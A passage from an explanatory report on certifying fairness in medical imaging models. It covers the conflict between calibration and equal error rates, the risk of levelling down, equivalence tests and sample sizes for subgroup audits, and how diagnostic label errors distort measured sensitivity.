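Ill patients have an average score of 41% in group A and 27% in group C. For healthy patients, the averages are 6.6% and 3.8%. No adjustment can close both gaps and keep the scores calibrated.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a calibrated model can meet one of the two error conditions in equalised odds, such as equal average scores for ill patients across groups, but not both. To meet one, the developer replaces the scores of a random share of patients in the better-served group with that group's disease prevalence. The paper proves that no calibrated alternative does better if nobody can improve the model for the other group.

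In the example, matching the average scores of ill patients would require giving 44% of group A a score of 10%, regardless of their images. At a threshold of 40%, the model would call all of those patients negative, and sensitivity in group A would fall from 80% to 45% with no benefit to group C. Pleiss and colleagues call the method "fundamentally unsatisfactory" because most practitioners would object to withholding predictions at random, especially in health care. They suggest it may be better to choose between calibration and equal error rates than to pursue a weakened form of both.

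### Near-equality and separate decisions

Exact equality is a strict standard, and a certificate would allow a margin. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that a small margin removes much of the conflict between criteria. They divided the possible values of sensitivity, FPR and PPV into steps of one percentage point, then counted the combinations in which two groups stayed within the margin on all three. Across all pairs of prevalences, the count rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a margin of 10 points. With a margin of 5 points, they found such combinations when the groups' prevalences differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes by up to 20.

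They then looked for such combinations in five real datasets on school examinations, student performance, loans, diabetes symptoms and a US population survey. All but three of the 32 pairings of an outcome with a personal attribute had a solution.

These findings are encouraging, but less so for imaging. Bell and colleagues found the most solutions when prevalence was near 50% in both groups, but screening programmes look for diseases that affect perhaps one person in a hundred. At least two of their three failures had an overall prevalence below 12%. Dividing patients by several attributes at once, such as race and sex, also tends to widen the differences in prevalence and leave fewer solutions. When Bell and colleagues searched the real datasets, they selected people whose outcomes they already knew. This showed that a fair selection exists, not that a model could make it from an X-ray.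 They leave open how to find such a model.

Groups can also fall within a margin set in percentage points and still differ greatly in relative terms. If the model had a sensitivity of 80% and an FPR of 5% in group B, its PPV would be 46%. All three measures would be within 5 points of group A's, but healthy patients in group A would be twice as likely to get a false alarm. In breast screening, where human readers recall around 4% or 5% of women, a 5-point margin on FPR would allow almost any difference between groups. The margin therefore has to suit the measure and the disease.

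Another reply is to keep the scores calibrated and apply equalised odds only to the decisions based on them. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) point out in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that the theorems require both of the same output, either a score or a yes-or-no call. Both can hold for groups A and B if they apply to different outputs. In group A, 47% of patients with a positive call and 2.4% of those with a negative call have the disease, and in group B the figures are 30% and 1.2%. If the model reports these percentages as its scores, the scores are calibrated, and any shared threshold between 3% and 29% gives both groups a sensitivity of 80% and an FPR of 10%.

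In general, calibrated scores can produce equal error rates across groups if PPV in each group is at least as high as the threshold and the share of negative calls that miss disease is below the threshold. Better data make these conditions easier to meet. Reich and Vijaykumar wrote an algorithm that searches for the most accurate scores of this kind. On COMPAS, it removed the racial gaps in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

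Predictive parity still fails under this approach, and the scores have to be designed for a threshold fixed in advance. At a threshold of 40%, the two-value scores above would flag nobody in group B. Hospitals do change thresholds, as Kelly and colleagues did two weeks into live testing. Doctors would also receive a cruder score than the model could give them, so this approach is more useful for a product that outputs a fixed recommendation than for one that reports a risk.

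### Choosing a criterion for each use

The choice among these criteria is ethical, and it depends on what happens after the call.

In screening, the case for equal sensitivity is strong. A woman whose cancer the model misses goes home reassured and may not return for years, and PPV does not include her. There is also a case for equal FPR, because false positives lead to further scans, biopsies and worry for healthy people. Miconi describes error rates as the defendant's view of a test (what happens to me if I am innocent?) and predictive values as the judge's view. Screening programmes invite healthy people in, which is a reason to prioritise the view of the person being examined.

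Triage is harder because differences in PPV and in sensitivity can both delay urgent patients. When a model moves a scan up the queue, other patients wait longer, so PPV matters to everyone waiting. If PPV is much lower in one group, that group's false alarms delay urgent patients from other groups. Lower sensitivity in one group leaves more of its own urgent patients at the back of the queue.

Helping every group equally can mean different things when resources are scarce. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves that measures of equal benefit can conflict when they scale the benefit differently. Suppose urgent patients usually wait four hours in one group and two in another. Saving each patient one hour is equal in hours, but it cuts the wait by a quarter in the first group and by half in the second.

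For risk scores, calibration has the strongest case among the fairness criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if the same score means different risks in different groups, whoever uses it has an incentive to treat those groups differently. A doctor who knew that a score of 10% meant an actual risk of 5% for women and 15% for men would have to adjust every score for the patient's sex.

Calibration is a weak safeguard on its own, though. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that bases its risk estimates only on an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. Its scores can be calibrated for both Black and White applicants, and the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants in high-risk areas. Similarly, an imaging model could give everyone in group C a score of 5%, which would be perfectly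 calibrated but would not distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, reach a similar view from moral philosophy. They treat unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which must, among other things, leave a group worse off. A lack of calibration does this in some uses but not others, so an example that supports one criterion does not generalise. This seems right for imaging, where the same chest X-ray model could need equal sensitivity when used for screening and calibration when used to aid a specialist.

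### Equal treatment of equal risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel go further, arguing that differences in error rates are often poor evidence of unfairness because error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group. For example, suppose the model flags every patient in groups A and C whose risk is at least 40%. Sensitivity is then 80% in group A and 58% in group C, the FPRs are 10% and 4.3%, and the PPVs are 47% and 41%. Even the AUROCs differ slightly, at 0.90 and 0.87. These differences arise because more of the ill patients in group C have low scores.

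Whether a decision rule applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats patients at the margin, close to the threshold, but error rates average over all patients, including those far from it. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

Corbett-Davies and Goel would usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to all. The threshold follows from the costs of the two kinds of error. In the simplest case,

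$$t=\frac{\text{cost of a false positive}}{\text{cost of a false positive}+\text{cost of a missed case}}.$$

If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold for recall is a 1/20, or 5%, probability of cancer. A lower threshold would mean recalling some patients who can expect more harm than good from the recall, and a higher one would mean sending home some who should have come back.

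Group-specific thresholds break this rule. To raise sensitivity in group C to at least 80%, the hospital would have to lower that group's threshold to 10%. The model would then catch 42 of the group's 50 ill patients, or 84%, but the false positive rate would rise to 17%. A patient in group C with a 10% risk would come back for more tests, while a patient in group A with the same risk would go home.

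Corbett-Davies and Goel think that equalising false positive rates (FPRs) between groups can harm both. Using data on violent reoffending from a Florida county, they assumed that the best threshold for detention was 25%. The least harmful way to equalise FPRs required thresholds of 17% for Black defendants and 31% for White ones, so both groups faced the wrong threshold. They also equalised FPRs by discarding information about Black defendants until the AUROC for that group fell from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. In the 2023 journal version, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues conclude that common fairness definitions typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other policy would serve all the goals better.

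This argument is persuasive when the scores estimate risk accurately, but an auditor of an imaging model cannot assume that they do. If the scores are too low for one group, as in the second section's example of halved scores, a shared threshold treats patients with equal risk unequally. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept corrections for such errors. They note that women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffend about as often as men with a score of 5, and they favour estimates that take sex into account.

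Much of the dispute about group-specific thresholds therefore depends on whether the scores are calibrated within each group. If the scores are miscalibrated in one group, a separate threshold or a recalibrated score can restore equal treatment of patients at equal risk. With calibrated scores, a separate threshold makes error rates more equal but treats patients at equal risk differently. The race gaps in false positives that Lotfinia and colleagues found at a shared threshold could occur with or without miscalibration, and only checking calibration within each group could show which case applies. The practical objections by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, such as unreliable thresholds for small groups, apply in both cases.

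Corbett-Davies and Goel also mention reasons to set different thresholds for calibrated scores, including consequences that vary between people, limited resources and effects on third parties. For instance, finding a slow-growing cancer may help a 50-year-old much more than a 90-year-old, which could justify different thresholds by age. Race is a much less plausible stand-in for the harm of a missed diagnosis.

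A calibrated model with a single threshold can still underserve a group, for the same reason the bank's calibrated scores could. The ill patients in group C may have low scores because their disease is hard to see on any X-ray, or because the developer trained the model on too few images of people like them. In the second case, a better model would give them higher scores. An auditor who finds a sensitivity of 58% can't tell from the error rates alone which explanation is right, and would have to investigate whether a better model for that group is possible.

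### Making the better-served group worse off

The objection to equalised odds is that it can require making a model worse for one group without helping the other. Suppose that at an FPR of 10% a model catches 90% of disease in women and 80% in men. If nobody can improve the model for men, equalising both error rates at that FPR means lowering sensitivity for women to 80%. Ten more of every 100 women with the disease would then go undiagnosed.

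In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell use "levelling down" to mean reaching equality by making the better-served group, or every group, worse off. They trace it to a habit of measuring fairness only by differences in performance between groups. A gap of zero then counts as success even if nobody is better off, which runs against the field's aim of helping disadvantaged groups. They accept that levelling down might sometimes be justified, but find that researchers do not do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it. They propose starting instead from the harms people suffer.

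Levelling down also happens in real chest X-ray models. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang et al., 2022) compared nine methods for making models fairer on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The methods that achieved equal performance between groups did so by worsening performance for every group. This is worse than the example above, where the men lost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also considered minimax fairness, which aims to make performance in the worst-served group as good as possible. By this standard, a model with sensitivities of 85% and 80% in two groups is better than one with 75% in both, although its gap is larger. Methods designed to raise the worst group's performance did no better than balancing the training data. This is consistent with the finding by Lotfinia and colleagues that balanced data barely changed the gaps between races, because balancing can match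 more elaborate methods without removing those gaps.

A certifier could apply the same idea by setting minimum performance levels for every group. For example, a certificate might require a sensitivity of at least 80%, an FPR of at most 10% and a PPV of at least 25% in each group. Groups A and B both meet all three requirements, even though no realistic model could equalise all three measures between them. The impossibility theorems concern equality, so they do not rule out minimum levels. Minimum levels also remove the incentive to level down, because better results for one group can never make a model fail certification.

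Minimum standards allow large gaps between groups above the minimum. A model with a sensitivity of 80% for one group and 98% for another could pass, and patients in the first group could fairly ask why theirs is lower. A certifier could also limit the gap on one criterion and require the developer to close any excess by improving the worse result. If the developer can't, the certifier would have to decide whether to refuse a model that exceeds the minimum for every group.

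The theorems rule out certifying an imperfect model as fair in every sense when it is used on groups with different disease rates, but they allow a certificate for one chosen criterion, with or without minimum levels. The certificate could also state the inequality that results from that choice. For groups A and B, it would certify a sensitivity of 80% and an FPR of 10% in both, and include a warning to doctors that a positive call is correct 47% of the time in one group and 30% in the other.

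## How many patients are needed to prove equal performance?

Suppose a certifier requires a model's sensitivity for Black and White patients to be within 5 percentage points of each other. A developer tests the model and finds "no statistically significant difference" between the two groups. This does not prove equal performance, because a small enough study will usually produce that result even if the model is unfair.

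Suppose a model's true detection rate is 85% for White patients with a disease and 75% for Black patients with it. If the developer tests the model on 50 patients with the disease from each group, a standard significance test will miss the gap about three times in four. Very large studies have the opposite problem. With 100,000 such patients per group, the same test would usually flag a gap of half a percentage point, well within the margin.

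### Reversing the burden of proof

A significance test assumes that the gap is zero (the null hypothesis) and rejects that assumption only if the data would be very unlikely under it. An equivalence test assumes that the gap is at least as large as the margin, and the developer needs data that would be very unlikely if that were true. The method comes from drug regulation, where a manufacturer may have to show that two versions of a medicine behave alike. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) applies it to car insurance prices and argues that a firm should have to demonstrate compliance rather than wait for a regulator to disprove it.

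The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one for whether the gap is below +5 points and one for whether it is above −5, each at the 5% significance level. In practice, the auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and checks that all of it lies between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end. If the true gap is 5 points or more in either direction, the model passes at most 5% of the time.

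Huang and Hooker allow three verdicts. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from −2 to 4 is a pass and one from 6 to 14 is a fail. An interval from −10 to 14 is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass and should lead to collecting more data. The auditor has to fix the margin, the groups and the error rate before seeing the data, because choosing them afterwards undermines the stated error rate. Kelly and colleagues used such a margin to compare their mammography model with the human reader, but not to compare groups of women.

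Some methods that use the word "certification" pass a model unless the data show a gap between groups, instead of requiring evidence that the gap is small. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, mentioned in the first section, certifies a model if the confidence interval for the gap includes zero. Suppose the model catches 85% of disease in one group of test patients and 75% in the other. With 50 diseased patients per group, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −6 to 26 points, so the model passes. With 500 per group and the same 10-point gap, the interval runs from 5 to 15 and the model fails, which gives developers an incentive to test few patients.

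The method's statistics are sound. In simulations, its intervals matched their stated confidence level more closely than resampling intervals did, and they required far less computation. An auditor could fix the flawed pass rule by requiring the same intervals to lie within a margin.

The same choice arises when a certificate sets a minimum level for every group instead of a maximum gap. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) contrasts an optimist, who presumes that every group reaches the minimum, with a pessimist, who presumes that some group falls short. If the minimum sensitivity is 80% and the model catches 13 of 20 diseased patients in a small group, or 65%, the paper's formula gives a plausible range of about 48% to 82% for the true sensitivity. The optimist passes the model because the range extends above 80%, while the pessimist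 refuses it because the range also extends below. If the model caught 130 of 200, the optimist would refuse it too, because the larger sample would narrow the range until all of it was below 80%.

Himmelreich and colleagues worry that the optimist's rule discourages data collection. Their experiments on standard fairness datasets did not show this effect, because larger training sets also tended to produce better models. But testing a finished model on more patients doesn't improve it, so the worry still applies to an auditor certifying one.

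### The sample size for one comparison

The number of patients an equivalence test needs follows from the width of the confidence interval. Suppose the model's true sensitivity is $s$ in both groups and the auditor tests $n$ patients with the disease from each. The estimated sensitivity in one group varies between samples with variance $s(1-s)/n$. The gap between two independent estimates has twice that variance, so its standard error is

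$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2s(1-s)}{n}}.$$

The confidence interval extends $z_{1-\alpha}\,\text{SE}$ on either side of the observed gap. Here $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of a false pass, and $z_q$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $q$. For $\alpha=5\%$, $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645. The interval fits inside the margin, between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, only if the absolute value of the observed gap is less than $\delta - z_{1-\alpha}\,\text{SE}$.

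Even when the true gap is zero, the observed gap can come out too large in either direction. Let $\beta$ be the chance that a perfectly fair model fails to pass, so that $1-\beta$ is the power of the test. Each direction accounts for half of $\beta$, which gives

$$\delta - z_{1-\alpha}\,\text{SE} = z_{1-\beta/2}\,\text{SE}.$$

Substituting the standard error and solving for $n$ gives the approximate sample size:

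$$n=\left(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta/2}\right)^2\times\frac{2s(1-s)}{\delta^2}.$$

For a sensitivity of 85%, a margin of 5 points, $\alpha=5\%$ and power of 80%, the required sample size is $(1.645+1.282)^2 \times 0.255/0.0025$, or about 874 patients with the disease in each group. An unselected sample would have to be much larger to contain that many.

| Margin | Diseased patients per group | All patients per group, 5% prevalence | All patients per group, 0.5% prevalence |
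| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 219 | 4,400 | 43,800 |
| 5 points | 874 | 17,500 | 175,000 |
| 3 points | 2,427 | 48,500 | 485,000 |
| 2 points | 5,460 | 109,000 | 1,090,000 |

At a cancer prevalence of 0.5%, one group would need more women than the 115,973 in the NHS study by Kelly and colleagues. Cancer was more common in the UK data of Oberije and colleagues, but at the rates their human readers found, the test would still need about 88,000 White women and 109,000 others.

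The auditor does not have to run the model on all these people. Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease, so 874 confirmed cancers per group from an archive would be enough, if they were a fair sample of the cancers in that group. But the larger number of people must still have been screened to find those cancers. For a small ethnic group, one screening programme may take many years to find 874 cancers, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

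A 5-point margin isn't especially strict. If the model catches 85% of cancers in one group and 80% in the other, it misses 15 in every 100 in the first and 20 in the second, a third more. A 2-point margin would rule that out but would require about six times as many patients, because the required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the margin.

With fewer than about 276 diseased patients per group, a model with a sensitivity of about 85% can't pass even if its observed results in the two groups are identical, because the interval is wider than the 5-point margin allows. The Swiss mammography study by Blum and colleagues had 130 cancers in total. The AEYE-DS retinal trial, which found no significant effect of race, had 57 patients with the disease.

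The figure of 874 also assumes that the model is perfectly fair. If its true sensitivities are 86% and 84%, the auditor needs about 1,750 diseased patients per group to have the same 80% chance of passing it. Huang and Hooker give a general formula that covers a real but tolerable gap. When the true gap is zero, however, the formula gives too few patients, because it allows for the observed gap being too large in only one direction. In the example, it would give 631 patients per group, and the model would have only a 60% chance of passing.

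Some comparisons are easier. If one group is very large, its estimate is nearly exact, and the smaller group needs about 437 diseased patients instead of 874. Showing that a sensitivity of 85% is above a minimum of 80% takes about 315 diseased patients, because only one estimate is uncertain. This is a practical argument for the minimum levels discussed in the previous section. False positive rates are also easier to compare, because healthy patients are plentiful in screening. A false positive rate of 4% and a margin of 1 percentage point require about 6,600 healthy women per group. Certifying equalised odds requires both the sensitivity and false positive tests to succeed, so the shortage of diseased patients usually sets the limit.

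### Several images of one patient

The formula gives the number of patients needed, but the size of many test sets is reported in images. One patient may have had four chest X-rays in a week, all showing the same anatomy and disease. If the model misses the disease on one, it will often miss it on the others, so the four images add less information than images from four different patients would.

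A standard correction divides the number of images by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of images per patient and $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's errors on images of the same person. Suppose an auditor has 876 X-rays that show the disease, four from each of 219 patients, and the correlation is 0.6. These X-rays provide about as much information as 313 independent ones. An auditor who treats them as 876 independent X-rays will report an interval that is too narrow, and could pass a model on far too little evidence.

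Resampling or testing by patient rather than by image avoids the error, as Lotfinia and colleagues illustrated with a shuffled-label experiment. The same applies when the data include both breasts, several skin photographs or repeated hospital stays from one patient.

### Many groups at once

A certificate that limits the largest gap among five racial groups has to rule out a large gap in each of the ten pairs. The ten tests don't need a stricter error rate than a single test would, because the certificate is issued only if every pair passes. A certificate can be false only if at least one pair has a gap at least as large as the margin. That pair's test would pass it at most 5% of the time, so the chance of issuing a false certificate is also at most 5%, however many pairs there are.

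Requiring a model to pass every comparison makes fair models fail more often. If ten comparisons were independent and each had 80% power, a perfectly fair model would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Restoring the overall power to 80% would take about 1,580 diseased patients per group. The exact figures would differ for five racial groups, because some of their ten pairs share a group and are not independent, but adding comparisons always makes it harder to pass.

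Flagging badly served groups does need a correction, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the model is fair to 20 groups and the auditor tests each independently at 5%, the chance of at least one false flag is 64%. The common remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor ranks the $m$ groups from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the group's disparity were within tolerance). The limit for the $k$-th group is $k/m$ times the permitted share of false flags. The auditor finds the last group whose p-value is at or below its limit, then flags that group and every group ranked before it.

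Cherian and Candès audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They sorted 6,781 defendants into 58 overlapping groups by race, gender and age, and looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above the average. They limited the expected share of flagged groups that were flagged wrongly to 10%.

A certifier who wants to publish a figure for every group, or to certify only the groups that did well, needs more than a single verdict and can use the simultaneous limits described in the first section. Cherian and Candès tested a predictor that outputs a range of values meant to include the true value 90% of the time. They used 4,000 simulated cases and 1,275 overlapping groups, each covering an interval of the input variable. With 95% confidence, the range included the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every group of width 1 and at least 83.0% of the time in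 every group of width 2.

The first version of the method gave useful limits only for the largest groups. A revised version rescales the calculation so that the limits tighten roughly with the square root of a group's size, provided the group is above a chosen share of the data (1% in the example). This makes the limits for the largest groups slightly looser. The limits for very small groups remain wide because rescaling cannot add information about patients who are not in the test set.

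### Combinations of attributes

A model can treat men and women equally, and Black and White patients equally, and still fail Black women. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example. In a population split evenly by race and sex, a model labels Black men and White women positive and everyone else negative. Half of each sex and half of each race get a positive label, but the share for each combination of race and sex is either zero or 100%.

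When an audit covers combinations of attributes, the number of groups multiplies with each attribute added. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, before including age. Even if all these groups were the same size, including 874 diseased patients from each would require about 2.3 million diseased patients, which means screening about 45 million people at a prevalence of 5%. Real groups are very unequal in size, so the total would be higher.

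Sample-size rules for a whole population do not ensure enough patients from small groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* discusses a clinical model that predicts acute kidney injury. A widely applicable calculation gives a recommended minimum of 511 patients for developing the model, but a random sample of that size would contain only about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients, including those without the condition. The full dataset of 20,413 people contains 1,584 Black and 508 Asian patients.

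Kearns and colleagues tried to cover a very large family of groups without listing them. They multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population and require the product to stay below a limit. This makes the statistics manageable because the small groups with the noisiest estimates count for little, but it also gives those groups less protection. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that with a limit of 0.01, the rule places no constraint on a group smaller than 1% of the population, even if the model is wrong about every member. The rule can also penalise better data, because a gap of 70 points counts as 0.7 points when the group is 1% of the data and as 14 points when it is 20%.

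Checking so many groups is also a computational problem. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a group the model treats unfairly is equivalent to a well-known learning problem, in which one must find a simple rule that predicts labels better than chance without assuming that any rule in the family fits them well. That problem is hard in the worst case, even for groups defined by plain combinations such as "female and over 80 and uninsured". No known method is both fast and certain to find a violation whenever one exists. Ordinary learning software often succeeds anyway, and the team used it on a dataset with 18 protected attributes. But a search that finds no badly served group doesn't guarantee fairness, because it may have missed one.

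Hospitals usually record only a few patient attributes, so an auditor of an imaging model can probably list every combination of them. Six age bands, two sexes, five racial groups and three kinds of insurance make 180 groups. A computer can check them all in seconds, but the number of available patients limits the audit.

A certifier also has to name the groups in advance, because no certificate can promise equal performance for every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues note that the people a model has misclassified are themselves a group, and its error rate for them is 100%.

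Searching for groups that were not named in advance is still useful for choosing what to test. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) looks for groups in which a model's errors change, and it can split patients at any age instead of using fixed age bands. It also separates errors that lean in one direction from errors that only vary more. A gap found this way needs to be measured again in new patients before anyone relies on its size, because a search tends to pick out groups whose results look bad partly by chance.

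### The smallest gap an audit could have found

When patients are scarce, an auditor can at least report the smallest gap the audit could have detected. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated this for demographic parity in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a model gives a negative result to 30% of the population, a group of ten needs at least six negatives to show a significant disadvantage. If it gives a negative result to 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative results, because a smaller group is too likely to get all negatives by chance. Smaller groups fall in what they call the "no-power" zone, where no result could reveal discrimination.

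Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), calls the smallest disparity detectable at a given group size the "resolution limit" of fairness. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term for the point at which a group is so small that statistical uncertainty exceeds the gap. Both test the hypothesis that the gap is zero, so their limits apply to detecting unfairness. Proving that a gap is small requires even more patients.

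*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also proposes a fairness score that counts only the part of each gap that chance cannot explain. The score is zero whenever a group's confidence interval includes zero. This is reasonable for the paper's main purpose, deciding which gaps to correct during training, but the score "certifies" unfairness rather than fairness. If it were used as a pass mark, a model tested on tiny groups could score a perfect zero, which is the same flaw the empirical-likelihood certificate has.

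Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) show in *KAISEN* how often an ordinary audit runs into these limits. They built an audit procedure for clinical risk models, which predict outcomes such as sepsis or readmission from health records rather than images. They tested it on simulated patients, covering 16 diseases, 15 attributes and three combinations of attributes. The 78 subgroup cells had a median of 308 test patients. Fifty-four cells had fewer than 500, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

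For each attribute, Roy and colleagues used the number of diseased patients in the smallest cell to calculate the smallest gap that the audit had an 80% chance of detecting. The gap was the larger of the differences in sensitivity and FPR between the two cells furthest apart.

| Attribute | Average gap | Diseased patients in smallest cell | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
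| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurance | 51 points | 39 | 29 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 70 points | 3 | 102 points | not tested |

The age gap was never significant, but it would have had to be about three times as large for the audit to detect it reliably. For race and insurance combined, the smallest detectable gap exceeds 100 points, which is larger than any gap can be. The food security gap was smaller than the race gap but was significant more often because its cells were larger. Of the 15 single attributes, 12 had a gap below the audit's detection limit. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting that limit next to every result.

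The patients are simulated, so the gaps don't apply to real hospitals. A separate power table in *KAISEN* is unreliable. For groups of 8,000, it gives a 73% chance of detecting a 5-point gap but lists the smallest detectable gap as 1.6 points, which is hard to reconcile. The limits in the table above do match the formula Roy and colleagues give for them.

### The same patients, a different verdict

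Even with the same model, patients and threshold, an audit's verdict can differ between computers. Computers round numbers, and hospitals or vendors may run a model with coarser rounding to save time and memory. This can move a patient's score across the threshold if it was already very close.

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how much this matters for fairness audits. They ran conventional statistical models and language models on several makes of chip, using four public datasets on income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. The audits compared the gaps between groups against fixed limits, such as 5 points.

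Changing the arithmetic without changing the stored model altered some individual decisions but none of the verdicts in the main planned tests. Coarser settings, like those companies use to cut the cost of running models, had larger effects. Among 60 pass-or-fail verdicts, these settings changed 6 of the 17 whose confidence interval contained the limit and none of the other 43. Zhang and Chu divided the verdicts this way after seeing the results. They fixed the rule before testing a larger language model, where the settings changed 2 of the 5 verdicts whose interval contained the limit and none of the other 15.

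In the larger model's employment audit, the coarser setting selected 54% of people instead of 45%. The gap between the shares of men and women selected fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, and the equalised-odds gap fell from 5.2 to 3.9, so the model went from failing to passing. When Zhang and Chu made the coarser version select the same number of people as the original, it failed demographic parity again, so they do not conclude that it is fairer.

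They did not test imaging models, which may be more or less sensitive to rounding. But the data could not settle any of the verdicts that changed at the fixed thresholds. The three-verdict rule, applied to the same intervals, would have returned "insufficient information" for those audits rather than a pass or a fail. An auditor who tests one numerical setting and certifies another would still be certifying a slightly different model, so the description of the model version should include the software and precision settings.

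## Can the diagnoses and group records used in an audit be trusted?

An audit compares a model's predictions with recorded diagnoses and groups patients by recorded attributes. Both kinds of record can be wrong, and a larger test set doesn't correct them. If a hospital's doctors regularly miss a disease in one group, testing the model on a million of the hospital's patients instead of a thousand only measures more precisely how well it agrees with those doctors.

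### Where the diagnoses come from

The big public chest X-ray datasets contain too many images for specialists to label by hand, so researchers run software over the reports that radiologists wrote at the time. The CheXpert labeller uses hand-written rules to turn each report into a list of findings. A label can be wrong because the radiologist misread the image or because the software misinterpreted the report.

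Researchers also have to decide how to label a finding that a report doesn't mention or describes as uncertain. Lotfinia and colleagues counted a finding as absent if the report did not mention it, and left out images with an uncertain label. Zhang and colleagues counted uncertain fractures and collapsed lungs as absent. Two audits of the same X-rays can therefore use different reference standards.

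Zhang and colleagues also checked the labelling software by having a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that it had marked "no finding". The radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of those labels. The labels' accuracy did not differ significantly between sexes or ethnic groups, but with about 400 reports per ethnic group, the check could easily have missed a difference of 5 percentage points. Accuracy was worst for patients over 80 and best for those aged 18 to 40. The team's models also performed worst on the oldest patients, so bad labels may explain part of that gap. The radiologist saw only the reports, so the check can't show whether the original X-ray readings were right.

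Other reference standards have different weaknesses. Having a panel of radiologists label the images directly avoids the software's errors, but the panel members may all miss the same faint disease. A biopsy is the best evidence of cancer, but doctors take one only when something looks suspicious. Follow-up can reveal disease that everyone missed, but only if the patient comes back.

These errors may be more common in some groups than in others. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways one group could get worse labels. For example, the group's hospital may have a poor scanner or less experienced radiologists, or the labelling software may work badly on reports in the group's language.

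### The effect of a 2% error

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in two groups, both with a disease prevalence of 5%. In the first group, every diagnosis is correct. In the second, which has 10,000 patients, 2% of healthy patients are wrongly diagnosed with the disease, and these errors are independent of the model's.

| True state and record | Patients | Positive calls |
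| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill, recorded as ill | 500 | 400 |
| Healthy, recorded as ill | 190 | 19 |
| Healthy, recorded as healthy | 9,310 | 931 |

The auditor sees 690 patients diagnosed with the disease, of whom the model flagged 419. Measured sensitivity is therefore 61%, compared with 80% in the other group, although the model detects disease equally well in both. The measured false positive rate is still 10%.

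In general, if $p$ is the prevalence, $s$ the true sensitivity, $f$ the true FPR and $e$ the share of healthy patients recorded as ill,

$$\text{measured sensitivity}=\frac{ps+(1-p)ef}{p+(1-p)e}.$$

The effect is large because healthy patients greatly outnumber ill ones. At a prevalence of 0.5%, closer to that in breast screening, the same 2% error would reduce measured sensitivity to 24%.

Equal error rates in the labels don't necessarily solve the problem. If 2% of healthy patients in both groups were wrongly recorded as having the disease, but prevalence was 10% in one group and 5% in the other, measured sensitivity would be 69% and 61%. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that when labels are equally unreliable in every group, a model that satisfies equalised odds on those labels also has equal sensitivity for the true condition. But the proof assumes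 that the model's predictions carry no information about the true condition beyond what is in the recorded label. That assumption fails in this example because the model usually classifies the mislabelled patients correctly as healthy.

Missed disease has a smaller effect if the misses are also independent of the model's errors. If 30% of ill patients in one group were recorded as healthy, measured sensitivity would stay at 80% and measured FPR would rise to only 11%. In practice the misses are unlikely to be independent of the model's errors, because disease that a radiologist can't see is often hard for a model to detect too.

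### Disease that nobody confirms

Many patients never have the test that would settle their diagnosis. Suppose a screening model flags 80 of 100 cancers in each of two groups, and biopsies confirm all 80. The 20 cancers it misses in each group are found only if the patients develop symptoms and return. If follow-up finds 15 of them in one group and 5 in the other, measured sensitivity is 80 of 95 (84%) in the first group and 80 of 85 (94%) in the second. This distortion, which epidemiologists call verification bias, makes the group with poorer follow-up appear better served.

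An imaging test set misses disease in patients who were never scanned. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that US emergency departments are less likely to send Black patients than White patients for diagnostic imaging, after adjustment for other differences.

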